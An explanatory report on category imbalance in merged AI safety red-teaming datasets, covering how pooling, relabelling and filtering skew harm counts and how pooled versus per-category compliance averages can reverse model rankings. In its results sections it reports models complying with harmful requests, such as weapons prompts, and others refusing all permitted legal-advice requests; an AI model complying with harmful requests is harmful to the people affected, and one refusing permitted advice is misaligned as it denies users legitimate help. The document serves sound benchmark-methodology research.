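# Category imbalance in merged AI safety datasets and the use of new prompts to correct it

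## How does a merged safety dataset inherit its category imbalance?

Developers give large language models extra training to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with tax fraud or for a message threatening a neighbour. Researchers test this training by sending a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counting how many it carries out. Many of these test sets are merged datasets, which a team builds by taking requests from several earlier datasets, called source datasets, and sorting them under one list of harms. A merged dataset often has many requests for some harms and almost none for others. Much of this unevenness, called category imbalance, is already present in the source datasets.

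The requests are called red-teaming prompts. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), it began in military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, and came to AI through computer security.

A model can refuse such a prompt or comply with it. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that draws on ten source datasets, counts a reply as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the harmful request, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. Every other reply counts as refusal, including a "Sure" with nothing useful after it. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. A model that refuses every request, even harmless ones, gets a perfect 0%, so the rate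 measures safety only in a narrow sense.

The list of harms is called a harm taxonomy, and it usually has levels. SORRY-Bench has 4 broad domains divided into 44 fine categories, such as animal-related crimes and false advertising. Others are much more detailed, such as the taxonomy in *Opir* (2026), which has 16 categories at the top level, 126 in the middle and 854 at the bottom. There is no agreed taxonomy. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, one from the industry group MLCommons has become a reference point, but many groups still write their own.

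Reuse has nevertheless become common. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 from 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Some pools are now very large. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) draws 183,660 distinct requests from 31 public sources. The motives are mostly practical. Writing a dataset from scratch takes more resources, and some of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had used what was available at the time. One had chosen a dataset because earlier papers used it, which allowed a fair comparison. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, merged nine datasets into GuardZoo because each covered only a fragment of the risks.

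### The steps of a merge

A team building a merged dataset first decides which sources to use and how much to take from each. The sources differ greatly in size. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, the smallest dataset has 40 prompts, 42 datasets have at most a thousand entries, and 21 have a hundred thousand or more. Sources also differ in topic. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five benchmarks by meaning and found that one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm.

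The team then relabels all the prompts under one taxonomy, because each source arrives with its own labels or with nothing finer than "safe" and "unsafe". Mo and colleagues first merged categories that overlapped across sources, which left 19, and then merged those that often occurred together, which left 15. Three language models from different companies labelled all 32,460 samples. They agreed completely on 20,133, and people had to settle the other 12,327 (38%). Complete agreement meant matching on whether a sample was unsafe as well as on its categories, so not all of the disagreement was about categories. Even so, the amount of disagreement suggests that relabelling is more than clerical work. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), a survey whose datasets use at least ten incompatible labelling schemes, makes a similar point: "Mapping is a documented judgment,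 not a measurement." It keeps each dataset's original labels next to the new ones so that a reader can redo the mapping.

Then the team removes duplicates and weak prompts, though some teams do this before relabelling. Deduplication can remove most of the prompts. For *STAR-1*, a training set for safer models, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and had 40,961 left after deduplication, about one in thirteen. Some of the duplication probably arises because datasets reuse prompts. Several of the older datasets that Xie and colleagues survey include prompts from still older ones, so the same prompt can enter a pool through several sources. Xie and colleagues also excluded weak prompts, which they defined as those a model could answer harmlessly, because a harmless answer to such a prompt gives no information about refusal.

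The team then counts the prompts in each category, which also needs a rule, because some prompts fit more than one. In GuardZoo, 35% of the unsafe samples fall under two or more categories, and Mo and colleagues leave these out of their table of category counts. Wang and colleagues let one prompt carry several labels. A third option is to keep only the label the classifier ranks first. These rules give different counts for the same prompts, and the category shares add up to more than 100% if a prompt can count more than once.

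At this point, the team decides whether to rebalance. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) pooled 1,918,565 samples to train a model that screens requests and replies, and kept 1,121,574 after relabelling and checking. As a separate step, they then sampled these down to 811,897 so that the common harms would not swamp the rare ones. Xie and colleagues instead wrote new prompts for categories that had too few. A team can also do nothing and keep the category proportions that result from pooling.

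### The arithmetic of pooling

A category's share is the fraction of a dataset's prompts that fall in it. For category k in a pool, that share is

s_k = Σ_d n_d·p_dk / Σ_d n_d

where n_d is the number of prompts that source d contributes and p_dk is the share of category k within that source, measured under the new taxonomy. The top of the fraction adds up the category's prompts over all sources, and the bottom adds up all prompts. In other words, the pooled share is an average of the sources' shares, weighted by size.

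In an invented example, source A has 1,000 prompts, with 60% on illegal activity and 2% on self-harm. Source B has only 200, spread evenly over ten categories that include these two.

| | Prompts | Illegal activity | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 20 (2%) |
| Source B | 200 | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Pool | 1,200 | 620 (51.7%) | 40 (3.3%) |

Source B's prompts are spread evenly across the categories, but adding them to A barely reduces the imbalance. They double the number of self-harm prompts, which matters to anyone studying self-harm on its own. But more than half of the pool is still illegal activity, because A supplies five of every six prompts. To bring illegal activity down to 20% this way, the team would need to add 4,000 evenly spread prompts to A instead of 200.

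Pooling can't raise self-harm above 10% here, its share in the source that covers it best, because an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. The same limit applies when equal numbers are taken from each source. Combining 200 random prompts from A with all 200 from B would give about 35% illegal activity and 6% self-harm. This is an improvement, but it discards 800 prompts and works only because B differs from A. If self-harm were rare in both sources, it would stay rare under any weighting. Adding 89 new self-harm prompts to the original pool of 1,200 would bring the category to 10%.

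Real pools have more sources and less lopsided weights, but larger sources still have more effect on the pool's category shares. The largest source in GuardZoo contributes 9,219 of the 32,460 samples, and the smallest contributes 632. If a category's share of the largest source were ten percentage points higher, its share of the pool would rise by 2.8 points. The same change in the smallest source would raise it by 0.2 points.

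### Three causes of a low count

The formula assumes that the merge keeps every prompt and labels it correctly. Real merges can lose or mislabel prompts, and a category can end up nearly empty for three reasons.

The simplest reason a merged dataset has few prompts in a category is that its sources lack them. When Xie and colleagues sorted the prompts from their ten sources into 44 categories, the distribution was already uneven before any filtering, and only some of the sources covered legal advice or political campaigning. Filling these gaps requires writing new prompts.

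Another is that the sources had the prompts and the filters removed them. Filters do not fall equally on all categories, and it is hard to say in advance which way they will push. One practitioner in the interviews complained that many entries in BeaverTails, a widely used source, merely reword the same harmful action. If a common harm consists largely of rewordings, deduplication evens the pool out. If the few prompts on a rare harm are copies that passed from dataset to dataset, deduplication makes the category rarer still. Quality filters have quirks of their own. Wang and colleagues had one model answer each of their 41,000 or so prompts and another score the reasoning and the answer, and they kept only the 2,368 cases with full marks on all three criteria. A perfectly good prompt could therefore drop out because the model had answered it badly, and a category that the model handles poorly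 would shrink through no fault of its prompts. (They did go on to thin out the overfull sources and categories, which brought the set to 1,000.)

Finally, relabelling may have moved the prompts to a different category. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a deceptive email meant to steal bank details, which their classifier filed under privacy. SORRY-Bench's taxonomy puts phishing emails under fraud. Both choices are defensible, but a team that merged datasets under the first scheme could conclude that it was short of fraud prompts when it had plenty. Prompts can also end up in a catch-all category. Xie and colleagues told their classifier to answer "Others" whenever it was unsure or a request seemed neutral, a rule that seems likely to remove the most prompts from the categories of milder-looking harms. Four of them then read everything in "Others" and revised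 the taxonomy, repeating the process several times.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered the last two causes together in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. They started with SORRY-Bench, which has exactly ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, and re-sorted it into the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that flags unsafe text. Llama Guard 3 classified only 353 of the 440 prompts as unsafe, so they dropped the other 87. Spread evenly, 353 prompts would put about 25 in each category. Li and colleagues wanted only ten per category, yet their procedure still had to allow for adding prompts from logs of real conversations to categories where SORRY-Bench had too few. A dataset that is balanced under one taxonomy may not be balanced under another, and it won't be under a much finer one. For example, the 1,200 prompts of the invented pool would average only 1.4 per label if sorted into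 *Opir*'s 854 bottom-level labels.

To tell the causes apart, a team needs to keep the original labels and record the category counts after every step. Suppose the sources labelled 60 prompts as self-harm and the final table has 12. If 58 remained after relabelling, the filters caused most of the loss, and the team should check the removed prompts before writing new ones. If 15 remained after relabelling, most of the missing prompts are probably in a neighbouring category.

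### Inherited definitions

People who reuse data mostly don't use relabelling to apply their own definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who work with red-teaming datasets, ten of whom reused existing ones. These ten tended to adopt the source's definitions of harm along with its prompts, and people in this sample rarely challenged a definition once a dataset had fixed it. One built a new method on the 14 harm categories from BeaverTails. Others used automatic classifiers to pick out the harmful prompts or replies, and so adopted the classifier's definition of harm and its thresholds. One said that the definition of toxicity in the work was "inherited" from an earlier paper.

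One practitioner removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, another popular source, because the labels didn't fit his understanding of a copyright violation. Those prompts were about a fifth of the 510 samples that Xie and colleagues count in HarmBench.

Merged datasets inherit choices about what to sample in the same way. A practitioner explained that most of the data in one project concerned illegal suggestions because these seemed the most important and straightforward, while fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. That ranking may well be sensible, but the next team to pool the dataset receives it as a p_dk and can't tell from the number that it began as somebody's opinion.

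The twenty-two interviews can show how a merged dataset inherits its imbalance, but not how often this happens. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, all had a background in computer science, and the interviewers had first invited the makers and users of the most visible datasets. Builders of large merged benchmarks often work harder on their definitions than these participants did, as the repeated revisions behind SORRY-Bench show. But its taxonomy still came from the categories of its ten source datasets, plus any new ones found among prompts that fitted none of them, so a harm absent from all ten sources was unlikely to be included. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had samples for every category in a published taxonomy, and by that standard a harm missing from the taxonomy can't count as a gap.

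## Which harms do pooled prompts overrepresent and underrepresent?

The most detailed count comes from the early stages of SORRY-Bench, when Xie and colleagues gathered 3,656 prompts from ten earlier datasets and had GPT-4 assign each to one of 44 fine-grained categories. An even spread would have put about 83 prompts in each category. Four categories had far more: breaking into computer systems, fraud, sexually explicit content and the promotion of social stereotypes. Self-harm, crimes against animals and requests for somebody's personal data had far fewer. Fraud had about three times as many prompts as self-harm.

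A category is overrepresented here if it has more prompts than it would if the 3,656 prompts were split equally among the 44 categories. Xie and colleagues justify this baseline by arguing that a model that fails on a neglected harm can do as much damage as one that fails on a common harm. A test meant to resemble what people type into chatbots would use different proportions, and by that standard different categories might be overrepresented.

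### Do violence and illegal activity dominate?

Violent crime is one of the 44 categories, but it isn't among the four that Xie and colleagues single out as overrepresented. Safety datasets are often described as mostly violence and illegal activity, and this count gives little support to the part about violence.

Whether illegal activity is overrepresented depends on how broadly the category is defined. SORRY-Bench has a domain for help with crimes and other legal wrongs that contains 19 of its 44 fine categories. These include self-harm, crimes against animals and personal-data violations, as well as fraud and system intrusion. A pool can therefore have many prompts about illegal activity but very few about several of the crimes in that domain. Even if every fine category had the same number of prompts, this domain would be the largest of the four, with 43% of the prompts, because the taxonomy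 divides crime into 19 categories and hate speech into five.

*A Study on Question-Answer Dataset for LLM Safety Evaluation* (2026) examined the category for help with illegal activities in AnswerCarefully, a Japanese dataset. The development set has 32 examples about terrorism, 28 about illegal drugs, 27 about illegal trade and 21 about violence, but the whole dataset has only one about theft, the most common offence under Japan's Penal Code. The shortage would have been obvious in a benchmark with a separate category for theft.

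Theft is well represented, however, in *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which merged eight sources under 66 fine categories and used a model to write further questions. The finished set has 964 questions on theft and 759 on violent crimes, but 114 on labour issues and 86 on trade affairs. The common description therefore fits this set better, at least at the finest level. It fits less well one level up, where all eight categories of illegal activity, including theft and violent crimes, together make up 16% of the 21,318 questions.

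The labelling rule can matter even more than the level. In *UnifiedBench* (2026), Sá, Senna and colleagues merged three popular datasets under seven categories, including "Illegal". They observed that every prompt involved unlawful conduct, so a broad reading of that label would have covered the entire pool. They instead used it only when no more specific category fitted. Sexual content, which was overrepresented in Xie and colleagues' count, has no category of its own in UnifiedBench, so nobody could tell from the labels whether the pool had too much or too little of it.

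Privacy's rank also varies between collections. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) has separate harm labels for images and model responses. Privacy is the second-largest category among the image labels, with 18% of the 73,253 that name a harm. Illegal activities account for 4% and defamation for 0.4%. Images aren't prompts, so the comparison with prompt collections is loose.

### What labelling errors could do to the counts

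All of these counts assume that the prompts are in the right categories, but Xie and colleagues report no accuracy figure for GPT-4's sorting. As a rough guide to the error rate, Li, Dong and colleagues had people check 458 SALAD-Bench questions, and the human label matched the automatic one 94.3% of the time. The match rate is probably lower for SORRY-Bench's pool, because SALAD-Bench accepted a label only if three models agreed on it, and a model had written most of its questions for a given category.

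Random labelling errors make a pool look slightly more even than it is, because a large category loses more prompts to other categories than it gains from them. Suppose that GPT-4 mislabelled 5.7% of the 3,656 prompts at random, and that the true counts were 240 for fraud and 80 for self-harm (both counts are invented). Fraud would lose about 14 prompts and gain about 5, while self-harm would lose about 5 and gain about 5. The measured counts would be 231 and 80, and the ratio of fraud to self-harm would fall from 3 to 2.9.

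GPT-4's labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain the threefold gap between fraud and self-harm prompts. If each category had 160 prompts, GPT-4 would have had to label half of the self-harm prompts as fraud to produce counts of 240 and 80, which is hard to believe.

Errors between neighbouring categories are a bigger worry. GPT-4 had to pick exactly one category for each prompt, and some categories overlap. The system intrusion category also covers "Data Privacy and Confidentiality Violations", and the harassment category covers invading a person's privacy. The personal-data category is narrower, and a typical prompt in it asks for somebody's telephone number. A request for help with stealing customer records could reasonably go under system intrusion or personal data. Prompts like this may therefore account for some of the surplus in system intrusion and some of the shortage in personal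 data.

Self-harm has a similar problem on a smaller scale. SimpleSafetyTests, a hand-written source of 100 prompts, groups eating disorders with suicide and self-harm, but SORRY-Bench puts its own example of a prompt that promotes eating disorders under unhealthy behaviours. If GPT-4 sorted prompts the same way during the merge, it moved the eating disorder prompts from SimpleSafetyTests out of the self-harm category.

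Allowing several labels per prompt would remove the need to choose one category when a prompt fits several. *A Study on Question-Answer Dataset for LLM Safety Evaluation* suggests this for AnswerCarefully, where illegally uploading a copyrighted video fits both copyright infringement and illegal digital activities. For SORRY-Bench's pool, a simpler check would be to merge the two or three overlapping categories and count again. If personal data, system intrusion and privacy-related harassment together had about three times as many prompts as the average category, the apparent shortage of personal-data prompts would mostly result from how the taxonomy separates these categories.

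### Empty cells in multimodal pools

Datasets for models that accept both images and text can also be uneven in where the harm appears. It may be in the image, in the text, in both, or only in their combination, as when a harmless-looking picture and a harmless-looking question together make a harmful request.

*USB* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45,300 items from 13 safety datasets for such models and sorted them by 61 risks and these four combinations, which makes 244 cells. After filtering, only 59.8% of the cells, or about 146, held more than 20 items. The original 45,300 items would have given 186 per cell if spread evenly, so the pool was large enough to fill every cell.

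The largest datasets filled the most cells, counting a cell as filled if it had more than 20 usable items, but each left most cells unfilled. JailBreakV, with 13,000 items, filled 30.7% of the cells, and Hades, with 11,000, filled 21.3%. No other dataset filled more than 10.7%, and two filled none. Among the smaller datasets, having more items did not always mean filling more cells. VLSBench filled 7.8% with 2,300 items, while VLSafe filled 4.9% with 4,100. Zheng and colleagues note that most existing tests pair a risky text with a harmless image, which leaves few items for the other combinations, whatever the type of risk.

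There is a complication in how they counted. Before filling the grid, they ran the items on ten models and removed any item that was harmless to all ten. A thin cell can mean that nobody wrote items for that risk, or that people wrote plenty and all ten models handled them safely. In the second case the shortage is one of difficult items, and more of the same kind wouldn't fill the cell. (Zheng and colleagues later raised coverage to 98.3% with generated items, which they tested on models and rewrote if they proved too weak.)

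A text-only pool runs into the same problem if it sorts prompts in two ways. *RedBench* (2026), among the broadest merges by number of sources, combines 37 datasets into 29,362 prompts and sorts them into 22 risk categories and 19 domains. That is an average of 1,335 prompts per risk, but only 70 for each of the 418 combinations of risk and domain. If RedBench were anywhere near as uneven as the pool behind SORRY-Bench, many combinations would have almost no prompts, too few to show how a model handles that risk in that domain.

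### One source can supply most of a pool

The number of datasets in a merged pool is a poor measure of the pool's variety. SALAD-Bench takes 5,885 questions from eight public sources, but 82% of those questions come from two parts of Anthropic's human-feedback data, one labelled "harmless" (4,184 questions) and the other "red-team" (659). The other six sources supply 1,042 questions in total, and the smallest supplies 42.

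For most purposes, the sourced part of SALAD-Bench is a relabelled selection from Anthropic's data with some additions. The larger Anthropic part makes up 71% of the sourced questions, whereas the largest source in GuardZoo makes up 28% of that dataset. A harm missing from the Anthropic data could make up at most 18% of SALAD-Bench's sourced questions, and only if the other six sources covered nothing else.

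These numbers describe the data after Li, Dong and colleagues removed duplicates and questions that a scoring model rated as harmless. Filters can remove most of a source that starts out large, so it is better to check the sources' weights at the end of the merge.

Sá and colleagues started with only three sources. Of their 810 prompts, 520 come from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 80 from JailbreakBench. AdvBench has no category labels, so two annotators had to read and classify all its prompts. Without such labels, a team can't know how much of each harm it is adding to a pool.

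Sá and colleagues wrote ten new prompts, the last in UnifiedBench, for a category called Compliance, which covers requests that push a deployed assistant outside its assigned role, such as getting a shop's chatbot to endorse a politician. Compliance is evidently the smallest category, since they say it limited how many prompts per category they could test. They give no counts for the other six, so it is unclear which is largest. The ten new prompts are the only rebalancing in the dataset itself. For their experiment, they drew ten prompts at random from each category, so the test was balanced even though the pool isn't.

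### Harms that no source covers

Finding harms that are missing from a taxonomy altogether requires a list made independently of the datasets. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws its list from 8 government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from leading AI companies. The list has 314 specific risks, grouped into 45 mid-level categories.

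They then mapped three existing benchmarks onto the 45 risks. SALAD-Bench covered the most, with 32 (71%). HEx-PHI, built from older datasets with help from models and experts, covered 23, and HarmBench covered 12. Twenty-one of the risks appear in at most one of the three benchmarks. The risks missing from all three include automated decisions about people (such as whether somebody gets a loan), non-consensual nudity, discouraging people from voting or otherwise taking part in democracy, and unfair market practices.

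SALAD-Bench's 71% is striking because a large part of this merged dataset is generated. SALAD-Bench used a model to write 15,433 questions in addition to the sourced ones, but requested them in existing categories. This procedure can expand a small category to any size, but it can't add a category that isn't already on the list.

A coverage count also depends on how researchers match benchmark categories to risks. Zeng and colleagues list discrimination against people with protected characteristics among the risks absent from all three benchmarks, although SALAD-Bench has separate categories for stereotyping by race, gender, age, disability and religion. Presumably they treated helping someone to discriminate as a different harm from expressing a stereotype, which is reasonable, but a more lenient mapping would have given SALAD-Bench a higher score. The count also gives every regulated risk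 equal weight and doesn't reflect how many prompts cover each one.

### Why some harms are sparse

The best-supported explanation is that the sources had aims other than covering harms evenly. According to Röttger and colleagues, researchers built safety datasets in parallel and for very different purposes, from reducing bias and toxic language to assessing catastrophic risks. The category lists of SORRY-Bench's sources support this explanation. Four sources have a top-level category for fraud, only SimpleSafetyTests has one for self-harm, and none has one for crimes against animals. A few others list "physical harm", which may include some self-harm, but a threefold gap between fraud and self-harm is about what one would expect from such sources.

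*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 benchmarks, defining safety broadly to include ethics and privacy, and found that 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they uncover. Zeng and colleagues write that benchmark builders often take their categories from earlier literature, intuition or common sense, so a harm that wasn't obvious to the builders of early datasets could easily be left out of later ones.

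Xie and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the pool leans towards harms "perceived as more prevalent". These may not be the most common harms. AnswerCarefully has only one item about theft, and would have had more if its builders had followed crime figures.

The requests people actually make to chatbots show another pattern. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues supplemented their balanced set of ten prompts per category with 60 more from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to keep some of the natural distribution. Fifteen of these were about child sexual exploitation, 15 were about sexual content, 14 were about hate and two were about violent crime. None concerned weapons, elections or non-violent crime, the category that would normally include fraud. Real requests are more concentrated than these figures suggest, because Li and colleagues capped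 each category to keep the common ones from dominating the sample.

If red-teamers may attack a model however they like, the harms in their prompts should depend on what comes to mind. The chat logs are the closest thing to a test of this idea, and they only partly support it. Free choice could explain the surplus of sexual content and perhaps of stereotypes, but it doesn't explain the large amount of fraud and hacking well. The comparison is also weak evidence because users of a public chatbot want different things than paid red-teamers do.

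The overrepresentation of fraud and hacking may have more to do with how easy those prompts are to write. Models wrote several of the early datasets. For instance, a model without safety training produced AdvBench from a few hand-written examples. With no quota per category, such a model will presumably repeat the themes of its examples and whatever it most readily associates with "harmful". Fraud and hacking also come in many variants, so new prompts about them are easy to invent and more likely to survive deduplication. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies compared how long it takes to write a good prompt for each harm.

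Copying prompts between datasets can preserve an existing imbalance. JailbreakBench records where each of its 100 prompts came from: 18 from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench or a related competition, and 55 of its own. Sá and colleagues removed 20 as duplicates when they merged the three datasets. About 25 of the 80 they kept therefore have an older origin, which gives the older datasets slightly more weight in UnifiedBench than their own rows account for. But selective copying can also make the mix of categories more balanced than it was in the source. JailbreakBench, for example, spreads its prompts evenly over ten categories.

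There are also ethical limits on producing prompts. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes two projects in which people with direct experience of hate speech or sexual violence, or of working with survivors, helped to create safety datasets. Working with slurs, stereotypes and accounts of abuse put the contributors' mental health at risk. Such prompts are therefore hard to produce responsibly, which is a good reason to think carefully before asking for hundreds more. But this doesn't explain the measured imbalance well, because sexual content and stereotypes are among the most plentiful categories in Xie and colleagues' pool, and crimes against animals are among the scarcest. Legal limits probably matter most for prompts about the sexual abuse of children, where a builder may prefer to write few or to withhold them. The chat logs suggest that a shortage there would be due to the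 builders' caution rather than a lack of such requests from users.

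## How does an uneven category mix change a safety score?

Researchers usually summarize a model's results on a safety benchmark as one number, the compliance rate over the whole dataset, which they compute in one of two ways. The pooled (micro) average is the number of prompts the model complied with divided by the total number of prompts. The category (macro) average is the unweighted mean of the compliance rates within each category, so every category counts equally regardless of its size. In SORRY-Bench, which has ten prompts in every category, the two averages are identical. In an uneven dataset they can differ widely, because the largest categories dominate the pooled average.

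Some well-known benchmarks report a pooled score as their headline result. *ALERT* (Tedeschi, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) scored ten models on 32 harm categories and weighted each category by its number of prompts, which gives the pooled average. *AILuminate* (2025), the MLCommons benchmark, bases its top-level grade on all responses together, though it also grades each hazard separately. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark, reports both kinds of average, calculated across source datasets instead of harm categories, and treats a large gap between them as a reason to look at the individual sources.

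### The difference between the two averages

Let s_k be category k's share of the prompts, c_k the model's compliance rate in that category, and K the number of categories. Then

pooled average = Σ_k s_k·c_k

category average = Σ_k (1/K)·c_k

pooled − category = Σ_k (s_k − 1/K)·c_k

The bracket in the last line is a category's share of the dataset minus an equal share. It is positive for overrepresented categories and negative for underrepresented ones, and the brackets sum to zero across all categories. If a model complies at the same rate in every category, that rate factors out of the sum, so the two averages are equal however uneven the dataset is.

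A little more algebra turns the difference into a product of three numbers:

pooled − category = r·v·σ

Here r is the correlation between category size and compliance rate, v is the standard deviation of the category sizes divided by their mean, and σ is the standard deviation of the compliance rates. A large v has no effect if σ is zero (the model complies at the same rate in every category) or if r is zero (compliance tends neither to rise nor to fall with category size). The sign of r determines the direction of the error. If the model refuses most often in the categories with the most prompts, r is negative, and the pooled average makes the model look safer than the category average does.

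### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts in three categories, and two models respond as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| | Prompts | Model A complies | Model B complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 700 | 5% | 15% |
| Violence | 250 | 10% | 15% |
| Self-harm | 50 | 60% | 15% |
| Pooled average | | 9% | 15% |
| Category average | | 25% | 15% |

By the pooled average A looks safer, and by the category average B does. Model B's two scores agree because it complies at the same rate everywhere. For model A, the formula gives +1.8 points from fraud, −0.8 from violence and −17.0 from self-harm, a difference of −16 points. Almost all of it comes from self-harm, which has 5% of the prompts instead of a third. (In the other form, r is −0.79, v is 0.82 and σ is 24.8 points.)

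The pooled ranking would flip well before the pool was balanced. The two models tie when there are about 183 self-harm prompts, or 16% of the enlarged pool. Adding 134 self-harm prompts to the original 50 would therefore be enough to make B look safer, if the new prompts were as difficult as the old ones.

Reweighting can produce such a reversal only if each model has the lower compliance rate in at least one category. If A had the lower rate in all three, it would have the better safety score under any mix.

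The category average has weaknesses too, among them that it depends on how finely the taxonomy divides each harm. If the builder split fraud into four categories, such as tax fraud and phishing, and A complied with 5% of the prompts in each, there would be six categories in total and A's category average would drop from 25% to 15%, level with B. With five fraud categories, A would be ahead again, although neither model had changed.

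The category average is also noisier than the pooled average, because a third of it depends on just 50 self-harm prompts. The standard error, which measures how much a score would vary if the team drew other prompts of the same kind, is about 0.8 points for A's pooled average and 2.4 points for its category average. This much noise would not explain the ten-point gap between A and B, but it might explain a three-point gap.

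Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate for harmful requests estimates some quantity, which researchers need to define before they compare rates. Part of the definition is a distribution of harmful requests. On this view, the pooled average of a merged dataset estimates how often a model would comply if requests arrived in the same proportions as in the pool. Those proportions mostly reflect which datasets were available and how large they were, so the estimate seems to have little use. The category average assumes that requests are spread evenly over the categories, which is at least a deliberate choice, though a team may have good reasons to prefer another mix.

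### How much compliance varies between harms

In the example, model A's rates range from 5% to 60% across categories, and real models vary at least as much. Xie and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench on 56 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Averaged over all the models, compliance was 9% to 11% for harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, and 74% to 80% for legal advice, the promotion of a religion and the promotion of ethical beliefs. Moving ten percentage points of a dataset from harassment to legal advice would therefore raise an average model's pooled score by six or seven points.

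Average compliance was below 50% in 36 of the 44 categories, but some models differed sharply from these averages. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for legal advice, while Zephyr-7B-beta and an early Mistral model complied with every request in the three most-refused categories.

The category mix would hardly affect rankings if models that refuse well in one category always refused well in the others. Xie and colleagues checked this by correlating the categories across the 56 models. Many categories were correlated, but medical advice and legal advice had correlations below 0.5 with every other category. A benchmark's share of advice prompts could therefore affect which model ranks first.

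OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 30% of the prompts, while the November 2023 version of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 11%, even though OpenAI had put more work into GPT-4o's safety. Xie and colleagues attribute the increase to a deliberate policy change. In its published guidelines, OpenAI instructed the newer model to discuss sex in medical or scientific contexts, present controversial views and give useful information on legal, medical and financial questions. The gap would presumably have been smaller on a benchmark with few prompts of these kinds.

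In the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025), Xie and colleagues invite SORRY-Bench users to score only the categories they care about and ignore those they consider permissible. They also removed the impersonation category because its definition was ambiguous and most models complied to some extent. Dropping a category sets its weight to zero. If a model averaged 30% compliance over 44 categories and complied with 90% of the prompts in the dropped one, its score would fall to 28.6%.

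All of those models are now old, but the spread between categories was still wide in August 2026, when Li and colleagues published rates for 16 models, counting reasoning modes separately. The 16 included GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. Over all 16, compliance (full or partial) was about 5% for violent crimes, 8% for sex-related crimes and 9% for suicide and self-harm, but 53% for specialised advice, which covers legal, medical and financial questions. Even GPT-5.3, which refused 88% of the prompts overall, complied with half of those asking for specialised advice.

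GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also weak in different categories, so a change in the category mix could reverse their ranking. In their standard modes, both complied with about 12% of the prompts overall. Opus 4.6 complied with 50% of the prompts about indiscriminate weapons, and GPT-5.3 with 11%. Opus 4.6 complied less often than GPT-5.3 on defamation (8% versus 17%) and specialised advice (40% versus 50%). GPT-5.3 would therefore score as safer on a pool with many weapons prompts, and Opus 4.6 on a pool with many advice prompts.

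These particular figures are shaky, however, because there were only ten weapons prompts and the rates leave out requests that a provider's filter blocked before the model could answer. The filter blocked six of the 200 requests to Opus 4.6. If several of those were about weapons, a user would have got help with weapons requests less than 50% of the time.

### Do published rankings change?

No published study seems to report that reweighting or rebalancing a safety benchmark's harm categories changed the ranking of models. Some papers give enough detail to test this, and the results are mixed.

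In the results from Li and colleagues, the pooled and category averages differ by less than two percentage points for every model, and the only models that change places were already within one point of each other. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 are one such pair. Opus 4.6 complies slightly less by the pooled average (11.9% against 12.1%) and slightly more by the category average (13.3% against 12.5%). With 200 prompts, these differences are too small to justify ranking one model above the other.

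This dataset is a weak test, because Li and colleagues had already balanced most of it. Every category has between 10 and 25 prompts, so v is only 0.4. The actual gap for GPT-5.3 was 0.4 points, but with σ at about 13 points, even a perfect correlation between category size and compliance would have produced a gap of only about five points.

ALERT is larger, with about 15,000 ordinary prompts (plus a separate set disguised to get past refusals) and at least 100 per category. Switching from the pooled to the category average leaves all ten models in the same order. The largest change is for Zephyr, whose share of safe responses rises from 77.9% to 80.3%. Zephyr's category scores range from 44% for cannabis to 100% for two kinds of self-harm content, so with a shift this small, its safety can't be strongly correlated with category size. *GENEB* (2026) reports a similar result in genetics. It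 compares 40 genomic models on 100 tasks in 13 uneven categories, and the rank correlation between the models' orderings under the two averages is 0.988.

A larger change in weights does reverse a ranking. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* lists the refusal rates of 20 models from 2023 and 2024 for four harms, and each harm's frequency in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Sexual content appears in 5.9% of the conversations, violence and extremism in 0.8%, hate in 0.14% and self-harm in 0.05%. The paper multiplies each model's failure rate by these frequencies, one harm at a time, and states that this preserves the ranking of models. That is true for any single harm, because every model's rate is multiplied by the same number, but the order can change when the four harms are combined into one score.

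With equal weights, Claude 3 Opus fails to refuse 15% of the harmful requests and Llama 3 8B fails to refuse 17%, so Opus looks slightly safer. Weighted by how common the harms are, the figures are 29% for Opus and 20% for Llama, and Opus drops from third to fifth among the 20 models. The order of the two models reverses because sexual content gets 86% of the combined weight, and Opus refuses 69% of those requests while Llama refuses 80%.

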